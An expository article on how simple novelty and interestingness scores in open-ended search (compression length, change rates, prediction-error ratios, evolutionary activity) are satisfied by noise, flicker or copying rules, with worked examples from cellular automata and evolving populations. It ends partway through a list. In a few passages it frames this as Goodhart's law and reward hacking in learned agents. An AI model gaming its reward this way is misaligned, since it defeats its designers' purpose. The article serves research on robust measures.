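# Gaming of novelty and interestingness measures in open-ended search

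## What open-ended search is, and why noise satisfies simple measures of novelty

Open-ended search is computer search with no fixed final goal, intended to keep producing new and interesting results. The idea comes from artificial life, the field that tries to recreate properties of living systems in software, hardware or chemistry. It is modeled on biological evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of organism without aiming at any of them. Researchers have since applied the idea to agents that choose their own training tasks and to programs that look for new mathematics.

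An ordinary search, such as one for the shortest route between two towns, stops when it finds its target. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) note that a process can be open-ended because it never stops or because it has no specific objective. A rolled die has no objective but soon comes to rest, while a system that has settled into a repeating cycle runs forever but has in effect finished. They want both properties, and informally describe the result as the ability to keep producing "interesting" novelty (their quotation marks) without running out. The difficulty is in defining what counts as interesting.

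Researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-endedness. Banzhaf and colleagues found four families of definition in the literature: perpetual novelty, unbounded evolution, continual growth in complexity, and open-endedness as the essence of life. They concluded that continual novelty seems necessary but not sufficient, since a system can keep changing while only cycling through a finite set of forms. Eight years later, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, still found no agreed quantitative measure, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports no full consensus on the definition. Soros and colleagues also relay a list of signs that a system is not open-ended, which begins with a lack of change and a lack of novelty. Random noise shows neither sign, at least on a naive reading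 of "novelty".

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of open-endedness that excludes noise. It assumes an observer who watches a sequence of outputs and keeps learning to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is novel to this observer if, for any fixed t and any later output T, some still later output T′ has a higher expected error. It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that for t < t′ < T the expected ℓ(t′, T) is lower than the expected ℓ(t, T). An open-ended system meets both conditions. White noise on a screen does not, because once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, later frames are no more or less predictable than earlier ones. The definition lets the observer choose the error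 measure, and Hughes and colleagues say explicitly that interestingness enters the definition through this choice. Two observers can therefore disagree about whether the same system is open-ended, and anyone running a search still has to pick a measure.

### Why a search without a goal needs a score

A search with no goal finds more candidates than it can follow up, so at every step it must choose which to keep. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for an agent that picks its own training tasks. Restricting the agent to tasks it can learn is not enough, because it could keep rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely and learn something each time. To recreate the problem in one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 15 tasks they considered interesting from Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and mixed them with 90 boring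 ones (collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on) and 1,023 extremely hard ones. An agent choosing among these 1,128 tasks needs a score to rank them.

Designers want outputs that interest people, but a program can't measure that interest directly. They therefore use a proxy score, a substitute that the program can compute, such as the amount of change over time, the length of the output after compression, or the error of a network trained to reproduce the output.

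Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, measured how well such stand-ins work in mathematics. Contributors to Mathlib, a library of machine-checked proofs, mark some theorems as the main results of a file, and Gangloff tested how often a given quantity ranks a marked theorem above an unmarked one. Chance gives 0.5. The ratio of proof length to statement length reached 0.685, the height of the chain of earlier results beneath the theorem reached 0.725, and a weighted combination of features reached 0.783. Each proxy is therefore informative but incomplete. However, a search that used the ratio as its score would try to maximise it, which nobody was doing when they wrote the Mathlib theorems.

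This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Zhang and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model, M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them. Selecting the candidates with the highest M favours both high G and high ξ. How much harm this does depends on the tails of the two distributions. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected goal among candidates with measure m is m·σ²(G)/(σ²(G) + σ²(ξ)), so it still rises with m, but by less than m does. If instead ξ has a power-law tail thicker than that of G, the candidates with the highest M are there because of ξ, and among them M and G correlate negatively. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the same failure in training.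 It tracks the true reward as optimisation pressure on the proxy grows, and measures the damage as the drop in true reward from its peak to its final value.

With novelty measures, ξ is large for whole recognisable kinds of output, so a search can find such output without luck. A degenerate solution is trivial output, such as noise, flicker or a blank or frozen screen, that gets a high proxy score. When the proxy is an agent's reward, the broader term is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose in setting it. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) treats reward hacking as the form Goodhart's law takes in learned agents. *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) describes a well-known case from simulated evolution in which selecting bodies for forward travel, without penalising height, often produces a very tall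 body that falls over.

### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the late 1960s. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step. This rule is written B3/S23, for birth on 3 and survival on 2 or 3. The Game of Life is defined on an infinite grid, as in Stanford's *Conway's Game of Life* (2008), but a simulation has to use a finite one. Davis's simulation joins the opposite edges of its grid.

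The glider is a pattern of five live cells. At each step two of them die and two new ones appear, and after four steps the original shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal. Movement is not part of the rule, and this is the sort of thing people hope an open-ended search will find.

Such a search needs a substrate, the family of simulations that it looks through. One obvious family comes from changing the rule of Life. For each count of live neighbours from 0 to 8, the rule sets whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, hence 2¹⁸ = 262,144 "Life-like" rules. Davis's simulator can run any of them, at more than 22,000 updates a second for a 64 by 64 grid on a consumer desktop. No one can watch that much, and the simulator always returns a reward of 0.0, so an agent has nothing to learn from until someone adds a score.

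Even in so small a world, the right score to add is not obvious. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) tested all 262,144 rules for self-replication and compared the results with visual novelty scores that other researchers had computed for the same rules using a pretrained vision model. The correlation was −0.002, so in this case one property is no guide to the other, though both are reasonable to look for.

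Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes according to how they behave over time:

- Class 1: almost every starting state leads to the same uniform state.
- Class 2: the automaton settles into simple structures that stand still or repeat.
- Class 3: the behaviour is chaotic and never settles into a repeating pattern.
- Class 4: localized structures form, move about and interact in complicated ways.

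Classes 1 to 3 are analogous to limit points, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in dynamical systems. Wolfram judged that class 4 automata are probably capable of universal computation, which means that a suitable starting pattern could carry out any computation. The Game of Life has this capacity. Wolfram Science's *four classes of behavior* reports that slices through two-dimensional automata show the same four kinds of behavior. Wolfram recalls in Wolfram Science that he first identified the classes by eye, after looking at thousands of pictures. A few rules are borderline, and their class depends on which property one measures.

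The classes are numbered by apparent complexity, but Wolfram remarks that class 4 is in a sense intermediate, a mixture of the order of class 2 and the randomness of class 3. This complicates the design of a score, because a quantity that simply rises with activity or disorder increases from class 1 through class 4 and reaches its maximum somewhere in class 3.

### Four grids and three scores

The table shows three simple scores for four behaviors of a 64 by 64 grid of binary cells (4,096 in all) with opposite edges joined. In the first, the grid stays blank. In the second, a single glider crosses it under the rules of Conway's Game of Life. In the third, all cells are on at one step and off at the next. In the fourth, a fair coin flip sets each cell afresh at every step. Someone looking for signs of life would pick the glider.

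| Grid | Share of cells that change per step | Length of a description of one frame | Share of cells wrong after a 64-bit code, at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0 | about 1 bit | 0 |
| Glider | 4/4,096 | about 53 bits | 0 |
| Flicker | 1.0 | about 1 bit | 0 |
| Fresh noise | 0.5 | 4,096 bits | about 0.43 |

The glider loses two cells and gains two, so four cells change, just under 0.1% of the grid. In noise, each cell is a fresh coin toss that matches the old one half the time, so 2,048 cells change on average, with a standard deviation of √(4,096 × ¼) = 32 cells. Flicker changes every cell, so it scores twice as high as noise on change, and noise scores about five hundred times as high as the glider. A designer who notices the flicker might instead compare each frame with the one two steps earlier. Flicker then scores zero, the glider still changes only four or six cells, and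 noise ranks first because its score is still 0.5.

Description length is an idealised version of compressed length, the size of a state after lossless compression, which researchers use as an estimate of complexity. A blank frame needs about one bit, and so does a frame of the flicker, which is either all on or all off. For the glider, the code has to say which five of the 4,096 cells are alive. There are 4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094 × 4,093 × 4,092 / 120 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose them, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 53.1. (A few more bits have to say that the number of live cells is five. A code with a ready-made entry for "glider" would do better, since 16 shapes and orientations at 4,096 positions take only 16 bits.)

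Noise takes one bit per cell to describe, and a better code doesn't shorten the description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ self-delimiting programs of length n − c or less, so at most one string in 2ᶜ has a description at least c bits shorter than itself. With c = 20, fewer than one grid in a million can be shortened from 4,096 bits to 4,076. Nearly all possible grids therefore look like noise.

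The gap widens over a longer run. A hundred steps of noise take 409,600 bits to describe, while a hundred steps of the glider take 53 bits for the first frame, 18 for the rule and a few for the number of steps.

Rewarding a middling description length, around 50 bits, instead of the largest would not fix this score. A blank grid with a fixed patch of 53 cells set by coin tosses has the same description length as the glider, because description length measures how much there is to specify, not what the pattern does.

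The last column concerns an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Its reconstruction error measures how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. This error has some appeal as a novelty score because a network trained on past states should reproduce familiar states well and strange ones badly. Suppose the code has 64 bits. Blank and flickering frames need only one bit. Distinguishing every pattern of five live cells takes about 53 bits, so each pattern can have its own code and the network can reproduce a glider exactly. Training may not find that code, but this hardly affects the score, because a network that always outputs a blank frame gets only 5 of the 4,096 cells wrong.

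For fresh noise there is a floor, and it takes four steps to find it.

1. A 64-bit code has 2⁶⁴ values, so the network can output at most 2⁶⁴ different grids.
2. Let D be the share of cells that it gets wrong, with D below one half. The number of grids that differ from a given grid in at most that share of cells is at most 2 to the power 4,096·H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the binary entropy.
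3. Between them, the network's outputs have to come that close to practically all of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible grids. This requires 64 + 4,096·H(D) ≥ 4,096, or H(D) ≥ 1 − 1/64 ≈ 0.984.
4. The smallest D that satisfies this is about 0.427.

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy codes, turns this rough count into an exact bound on the average error. The network gets at least about 1,750 cells wrong, against 2,048 for blind guessing. Storing 64 cells and guessing the rest gets 2,016 wrong, so approaching the bound takes a better code. The bound holds for every network with a code of that size, however long it trains. The remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from randomness and no learning removes it. A network can memorise one fixed frame of noise and reduce its error on that frame to zero, but it cannot predict new noise. An agent rewarded for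 its own prediction error has the same problem when it watches a noisy television.

### Randomness and deterministic chaos

The coin tosses in the example are random by assumption. A cellular automaton has no such source of randomness, so the disorder it produces is of a different kind.

The relevant measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For true noise, the shortest program is about as long as the noise, since it has to contain the noise. The digits of π look just as disorderly, but Zenil (2019) points out in *Compression is Comprehension* that the formulae that generate them are compressed versions of π. Zenil applies the same reasoning to cellular automata and uses the simplified rule as an upper bound on complexity.

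The standard example is rule 30, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a single row of binary cells, where a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two immediate neighbours. Under rule 30, a cell is on at the next step if its left neighbour is on and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are off, or if its left neighbour is off and at least one of the other two is on. Even from a simple starting state, this produces patterns that look unpredictable. Wolfram proposed reading one cell every few steps as a source of pseudorandom numbers, and ran standard statistical tests on the output, as *Statistical equilibrium in deterministic cellular automata* (2015) recounts.

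Now build a fifth grid. Run rule 30 on a ring of 64 cells from a random starting row, keep every 48th row, and stack 64 of them. The result has 4,096 cells that look like coin tosses. Its shortest description is tiny, though: 64 bits for the top row, 8 for the number of the rule, and a short program that runs it. In principle it even passes through the 64-bit autoencoder without loss, because the top row can serve as the code. A practical compressor, which looks for repeats and uneven frequencies, has nothing to work with. (If one stacks every row instead, the disguise fails. Each cell then depends on the three cells just above it, and a compressor that checks those three can predict it exactly.)

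Finzi and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to predict cellular automata. They gave the models random starting rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later, on a dataset of 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, which is periodic, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 54, a class 4 rule, the loss kept falling slowly during training. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. In a separate experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, a transformer reached the best possible loss when it predicted forwards, but a gap remained when it predicted the earlier state from the later one. So rule 30 can be learned over a few steps, but over many steps its output looks random, at least to models of that size, even though a short program that applies the rule 48 times gets every cell right.

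Cryptography has an exact version of this idea. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a random one by more than a negligible margin. That such generators exist is a conjecture, though one on which much of modern cryptography rests. They also supply most of the "noise" in computer experiments. The numerical library JAX, to take the example that Finzi and colleagues give, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. The fair-coin grid, as anyone would actually run it, therefore has a short program too. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited computing time this makes almost no difference: the output has nearly the maximum possible unpredictability and next to no structure to learn. (They also define a measure of complexity that gives such output a low value.)

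Removing every random number from the simulator does not remove the noise that a score has to deal with. Seeds (B2/S) is a Life-like rule under which a dead cell with exactly two live neighbours comes alive and every live cell dies. Nearly any starting pattern grows into chaos that spreads over the whole grid. A search through the 262,144 Life-like rules for long descriptions or large prediction errors will find rules like this one, even though they are all deterministic.

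## Ranking cellular automata by compressed length

There are only 256 elementary cellular automata, so a researcher can run every rule, compress the output and rank the rules by compressed length. Zenil (2009), in *Compression-Based Investigation of the Dynamical Properties of Cellular Automata and Other Systems*, did this to classify the rules. Zenil ran each rule for 200 steps from a single black cell and compressed the whole history with DEFLATE, the algorithm behind gzip. DEFLATE replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, then gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. A clustering algorithm split the rules into 243 with short compressed lengths and 13 with long ones. Zenil identifies the first group with Wolfram's classes 1 and 2 and the second with classes 3 and 4.

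The groups don't match the classes exactly. Twelve of the 13 rules in the high group are rules 30, 45 and 110 and their versions with left and right, black and white, or both exchanged. The thirteenth is rule 73, which Zenil gives as an example of class 2. Rules 18 and 146, which Zenil gives as examples of class 3, are in the low group because they draw nested triangles from a single cell, and these compress well. Rule 109 is rule 73 with the colours exchanged, but it is in the low group only because both rules were started from a black cell on white, without exchanging the starting colours too.

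Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, took up the method in order to find automata that might support open-ended evolution. They compress only the final row. If c₁ to cₙ are its cells at time T, the score is

C(S(T)) = length(comp(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ cₙ)),

where ‖ joins symbols into a string and comp is again DEFLATE. After 512 steps from a single live cell, class 3 rules hold all six of the top places. Class 4 rules lie below the class 3 rules, and classes 1 and 2 are at the bottom. A search that kept the highest scorers would therefore keep disorder and throw away the gliders.

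The ranking gets worse if the rules start from a random row. In *Lempel-Ziv complexity analysis of one dimensional cellular automata*, Estevez-Rams, Lora-Serrano and colleagues (2015) ran the elementary rules for 10,000 steps from 10,000 random cells. They then estimated the entropy density of the result, the number of bits per cell that no compression can remove. The chaotic rules 30 and 45 reach 1.0, the maximum, but so do rules 204 and 170. Rule 204 leaves every cell as it is, and rule 170 moves the whole row one place to the left at each step. Both score as high as the chaotic rules because they preserve the disorder of the starting row, although they produce none themselves.

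*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022), a doctoral thesis that repeats and extends the 2019 study, adds that Zenil's clusters vary significantly with the starting state, the grid size, the way of writing cells as symbols and the choice of compressor. Zenil had partly addressed the dependence on starting state with a method that runs a rule from a series of starting patterns, each differing from the last by one bit, and measures how the compressed length changes along the series. According to *Asymptotic Behaviour and Ratios of Complexity in Cellular Automata* (2013), this measure of sensitivity exactly reproduces Wolfram's four classes for the elementary rules. However, it only classifies rules, and someone designing a search would still have to choose which class to reward.

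### Why a middle target fails

Class 4 lies between order and chaos in the 2019 ranking, so one possible fix is to reward compressed lengths near the middle. Cisneros and colleagues consider this but point out that disorder that is still spreading can also produce such lengths.

A small patch of cells set by coin tosses on an otherwise blank grid can match the description length of a glider, and a larger patch can match any other target. The length is about proportional to the share of the grid that is noise, so a grid that is one quarter noise has about a quarter of the maximum length. Any band of lengths therefore includes some of these partly random grids, except a band at the very bottom, where blank grids are.

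Real automata produce such grids without anyone designing them. In the two-dimensional experiments, Cisneros and colleagues start each rule from a random 20-by-20 square of cells at the center of a 256-by-256 grid. Suppose a rule produces disorder whose edges advance by one cell every 18 or 19 steps. At step 1,000, the disorder covers a square of about 128 by 128 cells, a quarter of the grid, so the rule hits a one-quarter target. A faster rule would have hit the same target earlier.

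The rules that people find interesting don't keep to the middle either. In the measurements by Estevez-Rams and colleagues, the class 4 rules have entropy densities all over the scale:

- Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, has 0.068.
- Rules 41 and 54 have 0.49 and 0.52.
- Rule 106 has 1.0, as much as rule 30.

A band around 0.5 would include rules 41 and 54 but exclude the other two. It would also include rule 4, at 0.54. Under that rule, a cell stays on only if both its neighbours are off, and the pattern freezes after a single step. If the band extended to 0.6, it would also include the chaotic rules 18 and 146, both at 0.58.

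### Joint compression and the rules that copy

A single frame can't show whether a structure lasts, so Cisneros and colleagues next compared two moments. They compress the states at times t − τ and t separately, then join them into one string and compress that. The joint compression score is

μ = [C(S(t)) + C(S(t − τ))] / C(S(t − τ) ‖ S(t)).

If a pattern from the first state is still present in the second, the compressor can replace the second copy with a pointer, so the joint string compresses better and μ rises. With an ideal compressor, the score runs from 1 to 2. Two unrelated states of noise, each n bits long, give (n + n)/2n = 1, while two identical ones give (n + n)/n = 2, ignoring the few bits needed to encode the repetition.

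This deals with fresh noise, but rules that preserve everything now score highest. When Cisneros and colleagues scored all 256 elementary rules from random starts, the highest-scoring rules either copied their input or shifted it sideways. A shifted row is still one long repeat, which takes one pointer to encode wherever it begins.

Estevez-Rams and colleagues independently measured nearly the same thing. They computed a distance d between consecutive rows. For two rows of equal compressed length, d is the compressed length the second row adds to the first, divided by the compressed length of the first, so μ = 2/(1 + d). The distance is 0.0013 for the copying rule 204 and 0.0017 for the shifting rule 170, so μ is almost exactly 2 for both. It is 0.85 for rule 30, about the value their method gives for two unrelated random rows of that length. For rule 110, which produces moving structures,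 d is 0.74. This gives a μ of roughly 1.15, compared with 1.08 for rule 30 and 2 for rule 204.

Cisneros and colleagues fixed the score by also requiring the compressed length to change by more than a threshold between the initial and final states. A rule that only copies can't pass, because the compressed length never changes. The rules that remained were complex but visibly structured.

Joint compression has another weakness on two-dimensional grids. DEFLATE reads a grid row by row as one long string, which puts vertical neighbours far apart. It also finds repeats only within the previous 32,768 characters. A 256 by 256 grid with one character per cell takes up 65,536 characters, so when DEFLATE reaches the second frame, the matching part of the first is already out of range. DEFLATE couldn't use the match even if the second frame were an exact copy of the first. Cisneros and colleagues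 mention this limited range as one reason they stopped using general-purpose compressors in two dimensions.

### Training at one moment and testing at a later one

Compression and prediction are related, because a symbol that a model predicts with confidence needs few bits. Cisneros and colleagues therefore replaced the compressor with a model that predicts a cell's state from the cells around it. The model's loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the cell's actual state. L can fall to zero if the neighbours always determine the cell's state, but it cannot fall below log k on new data if the cells are random with k equally likely states.

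Used alone, this loss ranks disorder at the top, just as compressed length does. The repair was to train the model on the grid at time T, leave it unchanged, and test it on the grid at time T + τ. The score is the ratio of the two losses:

μ_τ = L(T) / L(T + τ).

A low ratio means the model learned the first grid easily but does badly on the later one, as happens when disorder grows. A high ratio is supposed to mean that the first grid was not trivial and that what the model learned there still applies to the later one. Cisneros and colleagues expect rules with a high ratio to produce structures that persist.

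One model is a lookup table that records how often each state occurred at the centre of each arrangement of neighbours. The other is a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units, trained for 30 passes over the training grid.

The ratio is close to 1 for a degenerate solution such as a grid of three-state cells that is completely random at both times, because the best possible loss is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at either time. It falls slightly below 1 because the network fits some chance patterns in the first frame, which lowers its loss there and raises it on the second. A rule of thumb from statistics puts each shift at p/2N, where p is the number of weights and N the number of examples. A network whose input covers three cells in every direction has 48 neighbours, with three inputs for each, and about 1,500 weights. The grid supplies 65,536 examples, so each shift is about 0.011 and the ratio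 is about 1.09/1.11 = 0.98.

A frozen pattern scores exactly 1 because the two frames are identical. So does a pattern that only slides across a grid with joined edges, since every cell keeps its neighbours. Rules that copy and shift therefore score slightly higher than noise. On a blank grid, both losses approach zero and the ratio becomes 0/0. This type of network never assigns any state a probability of exactly 1, though, so a program would divide a tiny number by itself and get 1 (or an error, if both losses round to zero). If the whole grid flickers between two states, the result depends on τ. The frames match when the delay is even, giving the same result as a blank grid. With an odd delay, the model is tested on the opposite state from the one it was trained on, and the ratio drops sharply.

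Disorder therefore gets a clearly low score only under certain conditions, one of which is that it is still spreading. Suppose its edges advance by one cell every ten steps from the 20 by 20 seed. The noisy square is then 160 cells wide at step 700 and 220 at step 1,000. Nearly all the loss comes from inside the square, so with τ = 300 the ratio is about 160²/220² = 0.53. With τ = 5, the square barely grows and the ratio is 0.99. Disorder that spreads at the maximum speed of one cell per step fills the whole grid by step 118 and is stationary long before the test.

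The other condition is that the network is large enough, relative to the grid, to memorise noise. A network that could memorise the first frame completely would reduce both L(T) and the ratio to zero. The network that Cisneros and colleagues used is far from that, and by the estimate above it gives stationary noise a penalty of about 2%. More hidden units, a smaller grid or longer training would all increase the penalty, though none of these is related to how interesting the automaton is.

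### The test on 500 labelled rules

Cisneros and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They generated 500 random three-state rules on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell depends on itself and its eight neighbours. A rule counted as interesting if it produced visible, non-trivial structures. According to Cisneros's thesis, five people did the labelling and the majority decided. The majority labelled 46 of the 500 rules interesting, a base rate of 0.092.

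Average precision measures how good each ranking is. Going down from the top, one notes at each of the 46 interesting rules what share of the rules so far are interesting, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0.10, and the worst possible one about 0.05. The random score is slightly above the base rate because an early lucky hit raises the average a lot. The radius in the table is the number of cells the model receives as input in each direction.

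| Model and radius | τ = 5 | τ = 50 | τ = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, 1 | 0.387 | 0.377 | 0.358 |
| Network, 2 | 0.448 | 0.433 | 0.454 |
| Network, 3 | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.488 |
| Network, 4 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.527 |
| Network, 5 | 0.534 | 0.542 | 0.525 |
| Lookup table, 1 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| Lookup table, 2 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

The network does much better than chance. With radius 3 and a delay of 5 steps, its ten highest-ranked rules are all interesting. Its top 100, a fifth of the list, include 41 of the 46 interesting rules, whereas a random 100 would include about nine.

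The lookup table uses the same ratio and is no better than a random order. At radius 2 it is somewhat worse. A full table at that radius would need 3²⁴ entries, about 280 billion, but a grid contains at most 65,536 arrangements, so the table mostly memorises. To work, the score therefore needs both a comparison of two moments and a model that generalises from one arrangement of neighbours to similar ones.

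The network's results improve as the radius goes from 1 to 3. A wider view may help it recognise larger structures, but it also adds weights, and by the same rule of thumb the ratio for stationary noise falls from 0.996 at radius 1 to 0.98 at radius 3 and 0.95 at radius 5. Memorisation may therefore be part of the reason disordered rules score low. The results at different delays also suggest this, since τ = 5 does about as well as τ = 300 even though spreading disorder barely changes in five steps. Cisneros and colleagues report that the lowest-scoring rules are overwhelmingly disordered, but they give no score for pure noise, which would help separate the two explanations.

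They also turned each measure into a yes-or-no classifier, trained it on 70% of the rules and tested it on the other 30%. For compressed length, they set two thresholds and counted every rule between them as interesting. The network classified 95.3% of the test rules correctly, the lookup table 92.6% and compressed length 91.3%. Always answering "uninteresting" gets 90%.

The test set has only 150 rules, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Always answering no gets 135 rules right, and compressed length gets 137. A difference of two rules is no evidence that a middle target works at all. Even if compressed length gained two rules and lost none, both differences would go the same way half the time by chance. The network gets 143 right, eight more than always answering no and six more than compressed length. That is better evidence, though it still comes from one random split.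 Cisneros and colleagues also chose this ratio from several quantities because it scored best on their labelled data, so the results probably overstate its performance a little.

In a search of 2,500 new three-state rules, the 30 highest-scoring rules included several that produce gliders or small cell-like structures that interact. The Game of Life ranks in the top 1%, but only for runs that don't end in a static state. This fits the arithmetic above, since a static grid gets a ratio of 1 whatever is on it.

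In *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2021) used the same score to compare methods meant to shrink large grids without losing the structures on them. They counted how many high-scoring rules still scored high after shrinking. The thesis reports results for the 100 highest-scoring of 3,600 rules, with the grids reduced by a factor of 8. Plain averaging kept 19.3% of the rules above the threshold, a method that highlights rare arrangements of cells kept 82.4%, and an autoencoder kept 84.2%. The experiment used the score in place of human judgement, so it gives no further evidence that the two agree.

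### How common disorder is

The 500 rules were not a fair sample of all possible rules. A three-state rule of this kind is a table with 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, one for each combination of states of a cell and its eight neighbours. The simplest way to draw a rule at random is to fill in each entry independently, with equal chances for the three states. Cisneros and colleagues found that this gives completely disordered behaviour more than 99% of the time.

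The law of large numbers explains why. With so many independent entries, each state's share of the table is almost always within about one percentage point of a third, and rules with equal shares tend to be the most chaotic. Cisneros calculates how far the Game of Life is from such a rule. Of the 512 entries in its table, 372 lead to a dead cell and 140 to a live one. The probability of getting exactly this split from fair coin tosses is 8.24 × 10⁻²⁶.

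Because disordered rules are so common, even a small error rate matters for a novelty score. Of 10,000 rules drawn this way, more than 9,900 are completely disordered. If a score wrongly passes one in twenty of these, it passes about 500, and a person inspecting the results will see mostly noise even if the score also finds every interesting rule.

Cisneros and colleagues avoided the problem by first drawing the three shares at random, for example 10%, 50% and 40%, and then filling in the table in those proportions. This is close to an older idea of Christopher Langton, who started from a rule in which every entry leads to the same resting state and gradually redirected entries to other states. As he did so, the behaviour went from fixed to periodic, then complex, then chaotic. The thesis goes further and recommends a distribution that favours tables dominated by one state.

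About 10% of the rules drawn with unequal shares were interesting, compared with less than 1% of those drawn with the simple method. Ranking by the ratio of losses then raised the proportion from 9% in the whole set to 41% in the top 100, so the sampling method increased it by a larger factor than the ranking did.

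## Separating adaptive novelty from mutation noise in evolving populations

Unlike a cellular automaton, an evolving population has a steady supply of randomness, because offspring inherit their parents' genomes with mutations. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect, and their carriers soon die out. Researchers who study open-ended evolution are looking for adaptive novelty, meaning new variants that spread because they help their carriers survive or reproduce. A program that counts new genomes also counts those whose mutations are harmful or have no effect.

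A test population in *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2018) shows the size of the problem. It has 200 simulated organisms with 20-bit genomes, and every birth sets three of those bits at random. An offspring therefore has the same genome as its parent only one time in eight, so on average 175 of every 200 offspring differ from their parents. This figure depends only on the mutation rate and would be the same if parents were chosen at random.

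### Evolutionary activity and the shadow run

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced evolutionary activity statistics in 1992 to measure the adaptive part of evolution. In the usual version, from later work with colleagues, researchers first choose which components to track, such as single mutations, whole genomes or species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it is present. Researchers then follow three quantities: the average counter of the components now present, the activity of newly arrived components, and the number of different components, called diversity.

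A component can also last a long time by luck. To estimate how often this happens, Bedau and colleagues paired each run with a shadow run, a copy in which random choice replaces selection. Nothing in the shadow run is due to adaptation, so they subtracted its results from those of the main run.

For example, in a population of 200 where three offspring per generation carry a new mutation, the main run and the shadow run each produce about 3,000 mutations over 1,000 generations, so the difference is about zero. Suppose we count only the mutations that are still present 50 generations after they arose. By a standard approximation, a mutation with no effect on reproduction has about a 2/50 = 4% chance of lasting that long, so the shadow run should have about 120. If the main run has 150, selection accounts for about 30. If the two counts vary as independent rare events do, the standard error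 of the difference is √(150 + 120) ≈ 16, so one pair of runs is not enough to show that selection had any effect.

The two populations also diverge, so the shadow run eventually provides a baseline for a population that no longer resembles the main one. An encyclopedia entry by the International Society for Artificial Life describes a refinement called shadow resetting, in which researchers periodically reset the shadow run to match the main run. Even with resetting, the method works only if they can find and replace every event in which selection acts, which is hard in many simulated worlds.

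Once they have subtracted the baseline, researchers classify a system by whether each quantity keeps growing. Dolson and colleagues merged several versions of the scheme into one:

| Median activity | New components | Diversity | Type of evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | None | Bounded | None |
| Unbounded | None | Bounded | Uncreative |
| Bounded | Some | Bounded | Bounded |
| Bounded | Some | Unbounded | Unbounded |
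| Unbounded | Some | Bounded | Unbounded |
| Unbounded | Some | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The scheme originally used the mean counter, which can keep rising when nothing is evolving. Suppose 20 genomes are alive, one of which has survived unchanged for 10,000 generations, while the other 19 are mutants about five generations old. The mean counter is about 505 and will keep rising as long as the old genome survives. Subtracting the shadow run doesn't help, since without selection the old genome would have disappeared quickly. Alastair Channon proposed using the median, which is 5 in this example. The median is much better, but as Dolson and colleagues point out, it also grows forever if just over half of the components stay unchanged, whatever the rest are doing.

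A finite run also cannot show directly that a quantity is unbounded. Most researchers have judged this by whether a curve seems to level off. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical models to the data and taking the limit of the one that fits best, though this still extrapolates beyond the run.

In 1997, Bedau, Snyder, Brown and Packard compared two artificial systems with the fossil record. According to the abstract, cumulative activity increased in the biosphere but not in the artificial systems, which fits what most researchers believe. The comparison is imperfect because life on Earth has no shadow run. The fossil analysis instead assumed that any species successful enough to leave fossils had probably been well adapted for a substantial time.

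### MODES and the persistence filter

Dolson and colleagues wanted a filter that is easier to add to an existing simulator. Their MODES toolbox labels every organism alive at generation A, and descendants inherit the label. After t more generations, the program checks which labels remain. A genome from generation A counts as persistent if it still has descendants, and the program ignores the others.

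The program also removes the parts of each persistent genome that do nothing. It changes one site at a time, recalculates fitness, and keeps only the sites where the change makes a difference. Two genomes that differ only at idle sites then count as the same. MODES computes four measures from what is left:

- Change is the number of persistent genomes that were not among the persistent genomes at the previous time point.
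- Novelty is the number that have never been among the persistent genomes before.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any persistent genome.
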